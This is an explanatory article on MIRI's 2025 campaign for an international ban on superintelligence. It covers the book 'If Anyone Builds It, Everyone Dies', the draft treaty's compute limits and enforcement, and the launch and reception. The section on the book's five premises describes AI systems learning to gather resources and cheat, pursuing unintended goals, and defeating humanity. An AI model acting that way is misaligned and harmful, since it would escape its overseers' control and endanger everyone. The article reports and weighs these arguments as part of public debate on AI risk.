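# MIRI's 2025 campaign for an international ban on superintelligence, and how it was received

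## Why did a technical research institute turn to public campaigning?

In 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small American nonprofit known mainly for research, campaigned publicly for governments to ban the development of superintelligence by international agreement. The campaign centered on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and its president, Nate Soares, published on 16 September. For most of the previous two decades, MIRI had addressed specialists. Its leaders changed course between 2022 and 2024, after they concluded that research would not succeed in time to prevent a catastrophe.

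### Superintelligence, alignment and extinction risk

Superintelligence means an AI system much more capable than any human at nearly all mental tasks. Nobody had built one when the campaign began. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024), a plain-language statement of the institute's position, argues that one might be built soon. The leading AI companies say they want to build AI that can do anything a human can do, and MIRI sees no reason for progress to stop there. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and adding computing power to a program is far easier than growing a bigger brain. The program AlphaGo Zero learned Go from scratch and could beat any human player in three days.

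Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend. Engineers train a modern system on data until it performs well, rather than writing out its behaviour line by line. Good performance in training does not show what the system would do once it could outwit the people in charge of it.

Extinction risk from AI is the chance that advanced AI kills all humans, and many people outside MIRI take it seriously. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic joined hundreds of scientists and public figures in signing a one-sentence statement that put it alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited researchers in the field, suggested a 10% chance within 20 years, and in April 2024 said he actually thought the risk was above 50%. MIRI goes further than almost all of them and expects extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with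 anything like present methods.

### MIRI before the change of course

MIRI (2025) describes its main work from 2000 to about 2022 as technical research on how to build such systems without disaster. *Mission and Strategy Update*, which MIRI published in January 2024, gives a longer history in which the institute's goals and work changed more than that. Yudkowsky founded the institute in 2000, with Brian and Sabine Atkins, to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible. He assumed that a more intelligent mind would also be more moral. After looking into the question, he decided he had been completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment. From about 2006 to 2012, it put most of its effort into building communities, including the rationality community, a loose network of people interested in clear reasoning and in threats to humanity's survival.

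Research became MIRI's main activity again in 2013 with the Agent Foundations programme, which tried to describe mathematically how an ideal reasoner forms beliefs and makes decisions. A line of research involving more engineering followed in 2017. By this account, research was the main activity for only about half of the 22 years.

In December 2020 Soares wrote that the push begun in 2017 had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. MIRI spent the next two years looking for another plan and writing up its leaders' views, mostly for readers who already worked on the problem.

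### "Death with Dignity" and the call for a shutdown

On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky posted an essay on LessWrong, a discussion forum that many alignment researchers read, announcing that MIRI had adopted a "Death With Dignity" strategy. Although the title was an April Fool's joke, he sincerely thought humanity was almost certain to fail at alignment. He suggested that people working on it stop hoping to succeed and instead measure their work by how much it improved the odds.

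Yudkowsky measured "dignity" as the logarithm of humanity's odds of survival, log₂(p/(1−p)), where p is the probability of survival. Doubling the odds adds one bit. Moving p from one in a thousand to two in a thousand scores about the same as moving it from a third to a half, although the first change is only 0.1 percentage points. The measure gave people a reason to keep working when success looked remote, and he added that a lucky surprise would help only those who had prepared for it. In a reply titled *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, another forum member accepted the bleak premises but called the framing "demotivating and depressing".

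Yudkowsky already defended plain speech in the essay, writing that he had tried for some time to avoid panicking people and that it hadn't particularly worked. But he had little faith in persuasion. Even if DeepMind and Anthropic listened and backed off, he thought, Facebook's AI lab would destroy the world a year or so later.

A year later, in an article TIME published on 29 March 2023, Yudkowsky called for a worldwide shutdown, which would meet that difficulty by covering every laboratory. An open letter released the same day asked AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Yudkowsky declined to sign because he thought the letter understated the danger and asked for too little. He argued that researchers had taken more than 60 years to reach the AI of 2023, and that making a superhuman system safe could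 reasonably take half that long. They would also have to succeed at the first critical attempt, he wrote, because a failure would leave nobody alive to learn from it.

His terms were severe:

- an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exception for governments or armed forces;
- the closure of the large computer clusters that train the most powerful systems;
- a ceiling on the computing power anyone may use to train a system, which would fall as training methods grew more efficient;
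- tracking of every graphics processor sold, these being the chips that do the training;
- readiness to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear war.

The last item drew most of the anger, and Yudkowsky clarified it over the next two days. He meant that states should be prepared to strike a forbidden data centre with conventional weapons, even if its owner threatened nuclear retaliation. He had not proposed using nuclear weapons. He wrote that every law and treaty ultimately rests on force, and that he preferred to be open about what enforcement could require. He also said that he did not expect any of his proposals to be adopted. He had felt a "tiny flash of hope" when friends reported that people outside the industry, on first hearing of the danger, tended to say that perhaps nobody should build the technology.

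### The decision to campaign

In the January 2024 update, Malo Bourgon, MIRI's new chief executive, said MIRI had changed course because it had become less hopeful about a technical solution and more hopeful about communication. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some staff more than they expected, which made the remaining time seem shorter. In an autumn 2023 poll of most of MIRI's researchers, the median guess was that human-level general AI was nine years away. The public had also been easier to talk to than MIRI expected. Yudkowsky's article was TIME's most visited page for a week, and Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, opened a US Senate forum by asking those present for their probability of an AI doomsday.

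Page visits and a senator's question are thin evidence that a campaign could win a treaty. Page visits don't measure how many readers agreed, and the senator didn't commit to anything by asking a question. Bourgon himself wrote that such policy efforts seemed "very unlikely to save us", but that every other plan MIRI knew of seemed even less likely to. The case for campaigning therefore rested on the alternatives being worse, and it depended heavily on how hopeless one thought alignment research was.

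Lisa Thiergart, a MIRI staff member, dissented in a footnote to the update. She accepted a short-term push for regulation but thought research remained MIRI's real advantage. She wanted empirically grounded arguments aimed at government scientists, regulators and decision-makers in the AI companies, and expected more from a scientific consensus than from new rules within one to three years. Several readers who commented on MIRI's announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum were delighted, but one predicted that the institute would gain little political influence and would succeed only in putting people off technical work. A reader on LessWrong worried that if alignment appeared to make progress in the next few years, real or not, MIRI would struggle to get a hearing for anything else because it had staked its message on the problem's difficulty. The reply from MIRI's side was that people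 ought to trust the institute less if it turned out to be wrong about this.

### The communications strategy

MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) called public communication and policy change the institute's "new top priority". On 29 May 2024 MIRI published its plan, written by its communications manager, Gretta Duleba. The objective was to convince the major powers to shut down the worldwide development of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time.

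Duleba argues that lawmakers build coalitions by trading concessions, so a bill meant to keep humanity alive would probably end up too weak to do so. In Duleba's view, they would pass and enforce a strong enough bill if, and only if, they understood that misaligned superhuman AI would kill everyone, including their own children. Yudkowsky had ended his TIME article on much the same thought. Duleba cites no historical case or survey to support the claim. The claim that understanding would be enough looks weaker than the claim that it is necessary, because a government could fully accept the danger and still refuse to stop if it expected a rival to cheat.

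MIRI therefore aimed first at policymakers and their staff. Since some of them could not judge the argument, it also wanted to reach the advisers they trust, especially people with a background in national security. It did not expect to win over a large majority of recognised AI experts and did not think it needed to. The general public mattered because elected officials want to please their voters. MIRI still addressed technical readers, partly because they included its most committed advocates and partly because only they could hold its arguments to a high standard.

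Several people had advised Duleba to soften the message and stay inside the "Overton window", the range of policies that people treat as respectable to discuss. She refused. Many organisations already took the pragmatic line, and she said some of their staff privately agreed with MIRI while publicly offering a watered-down version, which left no one making the case candidly. She also thought audiences had grown numb to political manoeuvring and could tell when someone was managing them. Her most important reason was that a call for a worldwide shutdown needed the full argument, since a milder argument would justify only a milder law. She accepted that officials might discount MIRI or stop inviting it for a while.

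MIRI also made one softer request in the plan. While it argued for a shutdown, it wanted governments and companies to install an "off-switch", meaning international controls on the computing power that AI needs, with procedures ready, so that they could halt dangerous development if they decided to. MIRI did not want to give up the technology for good. Duleba wrote that never building smarter-than-human systems would be tragic, and that humanity should build them once it knew how to do so safely.

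MIRI distinguished lasting material, which it called "rock", from the "wave" of interviews and social media posts that follow the news. A television appearance would send curious viewers to a website or a book, and they would then follow MIRI for more. The lasting material came first, and MIRI was considering a new website, a detailed online reference and a short book for general readers, among other projects. It ruled out organising protests and building demonstrations of frightening AI abilities because others did both better. It also did not want to make Yudkowsky more famous and hoped to find a different spokesperson, but the following year he was one of the two people who represented the book in public.

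MIRI's strategy set no intermediate targets, such as a level of public support or a number of sympathetic legislators. Its goal was laws strong enough to stop frontier development worldwide, and Duleba admitted that the effect of any single channel was hard to measure. At the end of 2025, after the book had come out, MIRI still wanted to hire someone to find out which arguments worked.

### The technical governance team

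Even if MIRI persuaded a government to agree to a halt, that government would still need to know which chips to count and how an inspector could tell what a data centre was training. MIRI formed a Technical Governance Team to work on such questions, and the team's studies of whether anyone could monitor the relevant computing power supply the details of the "off-switch". The team later worked with Yudkowsky and Soares to draft the treaty text that accompanied the book.

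The team also took part in the kind of piecemeal regulation that MIRI distrusted in its communications strategy. According to MIRI's newsletter, in spring 2024 the team responded to consultations by two US government bodies, one on AI models that anyone may download and one on how federal agencies buy AI, and to a United Nations request for comment on AI governance. In 2024 and 2025 it joined working groups on the code of practice for the European Union's AI Act.

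### What the change cost

MIRI had previously aimed its outreach mostly at people who might do technical work themselves, and the habits it formed with that audience were hard to change. At the start of 2024 the communications team had two members, one of whom had done most of the work alone since 2014. In *MIRI Communications Team 2024 Recap*, Mitchell Howe described how new writers, who were used to teaching difficult ideas to ordinary audiences, disagreed with senior colleagues, who knew best how clever insiders go wrong. Each side doubted that the other's approach would work. The new website missed its launch dates, and Howe reported many false starts in trying to make the argument approachable without losing precision.

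The clearest loss was the Agent Foundations team, which left at the end of June 2024. MIRI announced in its newsletter that the researchers were "parting ways" with the institute to continue independently. Abram Demski (2024) wrote more bluntly in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that the change of strategy had "eliminated" the team and that he had been out of a job for more than a month. MIRI kept some alignment research, though by the end of the year a member of its communications staff described it as "much less than before" in a summary of the institute's work (MIRI, 2024). The loss was smaller than it looks because MIRI had already cut back its alignment ambitions in 2021 and 2022, when its leaders stopped believing in them.

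MIRI shifted money toward outreach, while its total spending stayed within its usual range. It spent about $7.1 million in 2025, compared with between $5.4 million and $7.7 million in each year from 2019 to 2024. By December 2025, the communications team had about seven full-time members, including Yudkowsky and Soares. The projected 2026 budget included $3.2 million for outreach and $2.3 million for research, with most governance work counted as research.

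## What does the campaign argue, and what does it ask governments to do?

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue from the way engineers build AI today that a superintelligence would kill everyone, and they ask governments to stop anyone, anywhere, from building one. The book outlines this demand, and an accompanying draft treaty gives the details. In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues set out a revised treaty for MIRI in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.

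### The argument in five premises

1. Engineers grow AI systems and do not design them. Training works by adjusting numbers called weights, of which a modern system has hundreds of billions or even trillions. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* compares this to giving a plant water, soil and sunlight without knowing much about DNA. Biologists can link some genes to some traits, but they could not read a person's DNA and predict how that person will behave. AI engineers know even less about how the weights produce behaviour. When a system threatens a user, they have no faulty line of code to correct.

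2. Training for competence produces goal-seeking. A system that keeps working towards an outcome, and tries another route when one fails, does better on hard tasks than a system that gives up. Training that rewards success therefore favours it. Soares told the Brazilian magazine Exame (2026) that AI systems learn tendencies and do not simply follow instructions. In the course of solving hundreds of millions of hard problems, they pick up whatever behaviour helps, including gathering resources and cheating.

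3. The resulting goals will not be the intended ones. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares explained this with the human taste for sugar and fat. It led our ancestors to eat healthily because of the foods available to them. Then people invented Oreos and Doritos, and the same taste led them to eat badly. A small difference between what people wanted and what was good for them grew large once their technology improved. Soares expects something similar of AI systems that are helpful today.

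4. A superintelligence would win a conflict with humanity. It would not have to hate people, only to want resources that they need to live. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the contest to a game against Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human. A player can't say which moves Stockfish will use to win, because that would require playing as well as Stockfish does, but can still be confident of losing.

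5. There is no second try, because nobody would survive the first failure. Soares told Exame that today's systems are safe because they would fail if they tried to destroy humanity. Steven Adler, in his review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes the authors' comparison with a space probe, which meets the real conditions of its destination only when it arrives. Controlling a superintelligence would be harder still, they argue, since rocket scientists at least have precise engineering to rely on.

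Much of the argument depends on the third premise. If a superintelligence had the goals its makers intended, its ability to win a conflict would matter far less. The fifth premise explains why the makers could not simply build one, see which goals it had and correct them. Sceptics and sympathetic critics dispute different parts of the argument. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, for instance, counts three premises that the authors defend at length and two that they leave implicit.

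### What the title claims and what it leaves open

The book's title omits a condition. Yudkowsky and Soares predict that everyone will die if any group builds a superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques" and with anything like today's understanding of AI. They don't claim that nobody could ever build one safely. The title also gives no date. MIRI writes in *The Problem* that it would be "moderately surprised" if AI more capable than any human were still two decades away, but the book's prediction doesn't depend on that forecast.

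As long as the condition holds, the claim has no exceptions. A careful company would fare no better than a reckless one, and the people of a country that won the race would die along with everyone else. MIRI therefore believes that the United States and China share an interest in stopping.

It is less clear how certain MIRI is. The title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* sounds certain, but *The Problem* calls it "very likely" that a superintelligence would pursue the wrong goals, and describes extinction as the "expected outcome". The difference matters because the argument has several steps. If each of the five premises had a 90% chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all five were true would be 0.9⁵, or about 59%. These figures are only illustrative, but they show that a conclusion can be merely more likely than not even when each premise is very likely.

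In the interview that Exame published in September 2026, Soares compared the title to warning passengers that they will die if their bus goes over a cliff. A tree might catch the bus, he said, but common sense is to stop the bus before discussing the exact odds. On this reading, the policy doesn't depend on certainty of disaster. Scher and colleagues likewise argue that a 10% chance of extinction would justify a halt, because governments already take strict precautions against dangers hundreds of times less likely.

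According to the Indian newspaper Mint, Soares puts the chance that AI causes human extinction in less than ten years above 50%. This estimate differs from the title's claim because it has to allow for the possibility that nobody builds a superintelligence in that time. Someone could give the same figure and still be almost certain that a superintelligence would cause human extinction if it were built.

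### An agreement built around computer chips

Nobody knows how far AI can advance before it becomes dangerous. MIRI's *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?* therefore says that preventing superintelligence "essentially amounts to stopping AI research and development entirely". AI progress comes from better chips, using more chips for longer, and better algorithms. MIRI wants governments to restrict all three.

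Scher and colleagues drafted their agreement for the United States and China, with other countries to join later. The two governments would form an Executive Council, which could act only when both agreed. A Coalition Technical Body under the council would track chips, inspect data centres and update the technical rules. MIRI's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanied the book, would instead create an International Superintelligence Agency open to all states, with a 15-member council that would decide most questions by majority vote.

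Both drafts rely on tracking chips because hardware is much easier to track than software. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them with machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Soares wants the United States and China to treat advanced chips like fissile material, the uranium and plutonium that can fuel a nuclear weapon, so that inspectors know where all the chips are.

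Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each country would have to move its larger clusters of AI chips into declared facilities and register their location, type and quantity. It would have to update the register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Inspectors would use cameras, power measurements and other methods to check whether the chips were running existing AI systems, which the agreement allows, or training new ones. If they could not tell, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

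### The thresholds, and what they would forbid

MIRI measures training by the total number of arithmetic operations it takes (floating-point operations, or FLOP) and hardware in units of Nvidia's H100, an AI chip that cost about $30,000 in 2025. The main limits in the November draft are as follows.

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training with up to 10²² operations | No approval or monitoring |
| Training with between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations | Advance report, approved techniques only, and written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
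| Training with more than 10²⁴ operations | Prohibited, unless the technical body grants an exemption |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ operations | Prohibited |
| Running a cluster more powerful than 16 H100s | Only in a declared and monitored facility |

The book sets the hardware limit lower, at eight of the most advanced chips of 2024. MIRI doubled it to 16 in the companion draft and judged that this was probably still safe for some time. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. Few individuals own that many, but the rule would still affect some researchers outside the large companies. MIRI's *But you’re advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips individuals can own* concedes that something would be lost, but argues that it is better to hamper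 a few people's projects with a limit that is too low than to set one so high that it could kill everyone.

The rules would prohibit training another general-purpose model on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, however careful the developer was. Scher and colleagues estimate that R1's training took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, four times the maximum. People could keep using the existing R1, subject to monitoring if they ran it on a large cluster. Developers could also train it further with up to 10²³ operations, a fortieth of the original amount, but would need the inspectors' permission above 10²².

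The hardware limit would make the rule hard to evade in secret. At full theoretical speed, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so they would take about a week to reach 10²² operations and about two years to reach 10²⁴. Repeating R1's training would take eight years, or sixteen under the book's limit of eight chips.

R1 was one of between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴ operations in mid-2025, and GPT-4, from 2023, had used more than ten times that amount. Scher and colleagues deliberately set the maximum below the existing frontier because they expect better algorithms to get more out of the same amount of computation. They would rather have limited what a system can do, but nobody can reliably predict a system's abilities before training it. They call their numbers guesses that need further study. The technical body could change them, subject to a veto by either government.

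The agreement also needs the thresholds because its legal definition of superintelligence would be hard to apply in advance. The definition covers any AI that "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity", and a government could not safely wait for proof that a system met it. The draft therefore treats any unauthorised training above the thresholds as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer intended.

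### Limits on research, and the exemption for narrow AI

A limit on computation would weaken over time if research continued. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen to a third each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁴ operations today would in a little over four years need only 10²², the level where monitoring begins. Governments would then have to monitor smaller and smaller clusters, and eventually ordinary computers. MIRI wants to restrict research to prevent this.

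The restrictions would cover four kinds of work:

- training methods that would greatly increase the abilities of general-purpose AI or greatly reduce the computation it needs;
- methods for spreading training across many places outside monitored facilities;
- better ways of manufacturing AI chips;
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

The technical body would decide which of this research to prohibit and which to allow under supervision. The ban would also cover funding, teaching and publishing prohibited research. In the companion draft, MIRI suggests that officials could interview people who used to do such research and track where they work. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

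The November draft is more permissive about research than the companion draft, which would restrict any work that improves frontier methods and all research into forms of AI other than machine learning. The November draft is stricter about training. It requires explicit permission for a medium-sized training run, while the companion draft would normally let a developer go ahead if the agency had not responded within 30 days of the developer reporting the run.

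Both versions exempt narrow AI, meaning systems built for particular tasks that don't have broad abilities. Scher and colleagues list medical diagnosis, drug discovery, materials science and climate modelling among the uses they want to encourage. The technical body could let a narrow system, such as one for self-driving cars, exceed the training limit. In the interview that Mint reported, Soares likewise said he wants to halt the training of general-purpose AI while work on cancer research and safer self-driving cars continues.

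### Sanctions and military force

MIRI's proposed agreement also includes measures against countries that refuse to sign, since they could still build a superintelligence. Members would refuse to sell these countries AI chips or chipmaking equipment. If there were credible evidence that a state or private group was trying to build a superintelligence, members could impose sanctions, freeze assets, deny visas or appeal to the United Nations Security Council.

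If those measures failed, or in an emergency, the companion draft would authorise "Protective Actions". A member state could sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize the chips, or destroy the hardware by military force. Members could take these actions against each other as well as against countries outside the treaty. This would provide a legal basis for the airstrikes on rogue data centres that Yudkowsky had called for in 2023.

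Under MIRI's proposed treaty, any use of force would have to be necessary and proportionate, and the attacker would have to limit harm to civilians as far as practical. It would also have to explain publicly what it was targeting and what would make it stop. It could not use the attack to annex territory or change a government, and the treaty's council would review the action afterwards. Members would promise not to retaliate against an attack that met these conditions, but countries outside the treaty would not be bound by that promise.

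MIRI acknowledges that similar treaties usually leave the possibility of force unstated, but it prefers to state it because it thinks an explicit threat deters better and allows the treaty to limit abuse. The precedents it cites include the cyberattack that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges in 2010 and the Israeli and American airstrikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. The November draft keeps force as a last resort. A member could leave that agreement on 12 months' notice, but during the year the others could take steps to ensure it did not keep the means to build a superintelligence.

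### A ban, a pause and pacing

A ban is a legal prohibition on developing superintelligence, either permanently or until certain conditions are met. MIRI wants a conditional ban with no end date, which could last for decades. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift it once alignment researchers had several years of success and experts agreed that the researchers' methods worked on superintelligence. Scher and colleagues would also want strong controls against misuse and a single, globally monitored project to continue development.

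A pause is a temporary stop to frontier AI development. The 2023 open letter called for a pause of at least six months. Scher and colleagues think that even five years might not be long enough, though it could reduce the risk substantially. They also reject waiting to pause until the danger is clearer. Once somebody had trained a dangerous system, governments would have to control its use as well as the training of new ones, which would require more intrusive monitoring.

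Pacing means deliberately slowing frontier development without stopping it, as several heads of AI companies urged in 2026. Under pacing, a company could still train another model on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, though perhaps later or after more safety checks. Under a five-year pause that covered models of that size, it could start once the pause ended. Under MIRI's ban, it would have to wait until the conditions were met.

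MIRI's proposed ban on superintelligence would also stop frontier AI development, because its training limit is below what leading developers were already doing in 2025. A law that prohibited only superintelligence, without such a limit, might leave today's companies free to continue. Bills and open letters define superintelligence differently, so two people who both support "a ban" may want to forbid different things.

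MIRI doesn't expect governments to adopt the whole agreement at once. In the companion draft, it advised against smaller steps that only kept a later shutdown possible, because it thought the situation was already out of hand, but by 2026 it was presenting a gradual route. Its *Summary* proposes that the United States and China begin by promising not to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and by tracking the chips in their own countries. They would then set up direct lines between senior officials and notify each other of major training runs, and only after that negotiate limits on training. A government could take these early steps without agreeing to a ban.

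## How was the book launched, and how many people did it reach?

MIRI announced *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in May 2025, four months before publication, and spent the summer asking supporters to preorder it. The book made the New York Times bestseller list, and its authors presented their argument to audiences as different as Steve Bannon's and Ezra Klein's. Most figures for the book's reach come from MIRI and don't include the number of copies sold.

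### Preorders and the bestseller lists

Preorders count towards a book's first-week sales, which determine its place on the bestseller lists, and appearing on them brings in many more readers. Soares explained in *Eliezer and I wrote a book*, his announcement on LessWrong, that early orders also affect how many copies the publisher prints. With a larger printing, shops have more stock, promote the book harder and display it more prominently. The first printing would come in mid-June and the second in mid-July, so he asked people to order before then.

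The publishers told MIRI that 10,000 preorders would give the book a good chance of making the bestseller list. Writing for MIRI in *Yudkowsky and Soares Announce Major New Book*, Bensinger said that 20,000 would make it almost certain and that 50,000 would astonish the publishing industry. He explained that MIRI's staff thought humanity was racing towards disaster because too few people knew of the danger, and because some who did were afraid of looking silly if they spoke about it. If well-known people began to discuss the subject openly, he argued, others would feel free to do so too, and a bestseller could encourage such discussion even among people who never read it.

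MIRI needed orders from many separate buyers, because the compilers of bestseller lists discount bulk purchases. Soares's post at first warned that bulk orders would hurt the book. A supporter who had just ordered ten copies replied that they would probably cancel, and others pointed out that the warning had since become milder. Commenters said that buying a few copies for friends and family was fine.

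Besides orders, Soares and Bensinger asked for introductions to famous people who might endorse the book. They needed these before 30 May for the praise to appear on the printed copy. Soares offered to tell people with large online followings when a post would help most. MIRI announced two online events only for people who had preordered: a conversation on 10 August between Soares and Tim Urban, who writes the blog Wait But Why, and a question session with both authors in September. MIRI also ran a competition for supporters to design advertisements, although it already had professional publicists and an advertising budget. The blog Astral Codex Ten, which has many readers in the rationality community, shared the book team's announcements.

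Before publication, a supporter gave a second-hand figure of about 5,000 preorders, citing one of the question sessions. That was half the target the publishers had suggested, but first-week sales would also count, so the book could still make the bestseller list.

### The publisher, the endorsers and the online supplement

A reader of Soares's announcement asked why MIRI would hold the book back for four months if the threat was imminent. A MIRI employee replied that September was about the earliest the publishing industry could release it, and that a more typical schedule would have taken another 3 to 20 months. MIRI expected a much smaller audience if it self-published the book. An established publisher, Little, Brown and Company, could offer a conventional media tour and a place in bookshops.

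In return, the authors gave up some control over the packaging. Several LessWrong readers thought the American cover looked cheap or self-published, and a former graphic designer posted alternatives. MIRI's side replied that authors rarely have the final say over artwork and that publishers in different countries had made different choices. MIRI had refused in 2024 to soften its message, but the British publisher used a milder subtitle than the American one. According to Wikipedia's article on the book, the British subtitle was *The Case Against Superintelligent AI*, and the American one was *Why Superhuman AI Would Kill Us All*.

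Another reader objected that the announcement quoted MIRI's own staff praising the book, and asked whether informed sceptics had seen a draft. Soares answered that the focus groups had consisted mostly of "completely uninformed folks" because they were the people he wanted to reach. He wrote that he and his colleagues had spent years arguing with informed sceptics, and that their replies to such readers would go into a free online supplement. According to a July 2025 appeal for volunteer translators, the supplement was planned to run to 150,000 to 300,000 words, compared with about 60,000 in the book. This kept the book short, but meant that a sceptic who read only the book would miss many of their answers.

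MIRI looked for endorsers well outside the field of AI. Its early list included the actor Stephen Fry, the biologist George Church, the computer security expert Bruce Schneier and Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve. Several former national-security officials also gave endorsements, some with reservations. This fitted MIRI's plan to reach policymakers through people they already trusted.

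Some of the praise for the book did not imply agreement with its title or support for the proposed treaty to ban superintelligence. MIRI's *“If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies” release day!* quoted the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who called the book's scenario "thought-provoking" and said it helped bring critical risks to light. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, recommended the book for understanding "the basic case" for worry.

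### Publication and the media tour

The British edition came out two days after the American one. MIRI reminded supporters that first-week sales mattered a great deal. It asked them to review the book on Amazon and Goodreads, make videos about it, and consider buying copies as Christmas presents. MIRI also published discussion questions for reading groups and offered them help finding facilitators and, in some cases, free copies.

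Other organisations held events or tried to keep in touch with the book's readers. PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in frontier AI development, scheduled eight readings between 22 September and 20 October, in London, Edinburgh, Berlin, Canberra and four American cities. It used the readings and a photo petition, which hundreds of people had joined, to gather support for a treaty. Center for AI Safety's *Why “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies” matters* offered readers a summary, a newsletter and the organisation's textbook.

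Newspaper and magazine readers could learn the argument without buying the book. Kevin Roose profiled Yudkowsky in the New York Times and interviewed him on the paper's technology podcast, *Hard Fork*. The Atlantic published an edited excerpt from the second chapter. Both authors spoke to Reed Albergotti of the news site Semafor.

The authors also spoke to audiences on the American right. Will Cain interviewed Soares on Fox News some months before publication, and around the launch Soares appeared on *War Room*, the podcast of Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. MIRI's main television successes were appearances on ABC and the BBC. The book's website also lists CNN and the American public radio network NPR as having mentioned the book, but those mentions could range from full interviews to passing references.

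The authors had more time to explain their reasoning on long podcasts and YouTube. They appeared on *The Ezra Klein Show*, which has a large liberal audience, Sam Harris's *Making Sense*, and *Breaking Points*, an online political programme with hosts from the left and the right. They also spoke with Hank Green, who makes popular science videos. MIRI counted these among its favourite interviews of the year for their content. Other creators made their own videos about parts of the book.

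MIRI says the authors' interviews and appearances have had "millions" of views, but it does not break the total down by programme. The number of people reached is probably smaller, since a person who watched three interviews would count three times. A view also does not show that someone watched to the end. The claim is plausible for programmes of this size, but it is MIRI's own estimate, and "millions" could describe a very wide range of audience sizes.

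### Sales, bestseller lists and translations

At the end of 2025, MIRI reported that the book had been an instant New York Times bestseller and had reached number 7 on the nonfiction list. In its March newsletter, MIRI (2026) gave its place as both number 8 and number 7. The New York Times publishes more than one nonfiction list, and MIRI doesn't say in the newsletter whether the two places came from different weeks or different lists. Wikipedia's article confirms an appearance on the list dated 5 October 2025. The evidence supports at least one week on the list, and neither MIRI nor Wikipedia claims a long run.

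MIRI's accounts of the launch don't give the number of copies sold, and it can't be worked out from a bestseller list, which only ranks a book against others sold that week. The publishers' advice about 10,000 preorders suggests that first-week sales were around that number or somewhat higher, but this is only an inference from a rule of thumb, and it doesn't cover later months.

MIRI did not expect the book to make money and was willing to take a loss if enough readers took the danger seriously. The authors had warned beforehand that they wouldn't "see a dime" unless it did far better than they expected. By December 2025, the costs of producing and promoting it had far exceeded any income.

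MIRI (2025) reported in October that The New Yorker had added the book to its list of the best books of the year so far. By March 2026, the book was also on the end-of-year lists of The New Yorker, The Guardian and the audiobook company Audible.

Spanish, Italian and Bulgarian translations were available by March 2026. By the end of June, Dutch, Korean, Portuguese and Japanese translations had brought the total to seven, according to MIRI's *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026). The publisher of each translation supplies its own translators, so MIRI could not release them all at once. In Britain, Penguin first issued the book as a £22 Bodley Head edition, and it also lists one from Vintage, an imprint that issues many of its paperbacks.

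The Chinese edition was the most important missing translation for the campaign, because MIRI's proposed treaty needs China's agreement. In May 2025, a reader who had worked in China urged MIRI to spend $8,000 to start the translation before the English text was final, and offered to contribute if money was the obstacle. In June 2026, MIRI still listed the Mandarin edition among the editions it expected later that year.

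### The pledge to march on Washington

In its 2024 strategy, MIRI had left protests to other groups. The book's website nevertheless invited readers to promise to march in Washington for an international treaty banning superintelligence. The promise would take effect only if 100,000 people made it. According to *March to Stop Superintelligence*, the sign-up page, a large march can be very powerful but a small one "can send the wrong message". If 100,000 people signed up, MIRI would aim to give at least a month's notice of the date.

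The condition lets people commit to the march without risking a small turnout. Someone who would gladly join a crowd of 100,000 might not cross the country to stand with 500, and if everyone waits for a crowd, nobody goes. The pledge also takes few resources to run, which was part of its appeal to the page's designer, who posts on LessWrong as Raemon. In early 2026, *Conditional Kickstarter for the "Don't Build It" March* reported 711 pledges. Raemon hoped to pass 1,000, the point at which he thought people might begin to take the march seriously.

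By the end of May, the page listed 1,056 pledges, about 1% of its target of 100,000, and 1,896 people who had asked for updates. The number of pledges had risen by 345 in three or four months, and at that rate it would take about 80 years to reach the target. Both totals are the website's own counts, and one supporter had joked about entering the same details twice.

This low number is weak evidence about how many people would march, because MIRI had not promoted the march heavily and Raemon expected any serious attempt to use a new slogan and a broader message. Several people on LessWrong told him why they hesitated. One agreed with the demand but not with the book's central claim, which the page presented as what "we believe". Another couldn't promise to attend on an unknown date. Others wanted a march of 10,000 in San Francisco first, so that its success could draw a larger crowd later.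 Raemon replied that smaller protests would take much of the same work and would tire out the people he hoped to bring to Washington.

MIRI continued to ask for pledges on its website in 2026, and some of its staff joined protests that others had organised. Several planned to attend a march in San Francisco on 21 March, where Soares was due to speak. The organisers wanted the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI to commit to pausing frontier research if every other major laboratory did the same.

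### The fundraiser and the "slam dunk"

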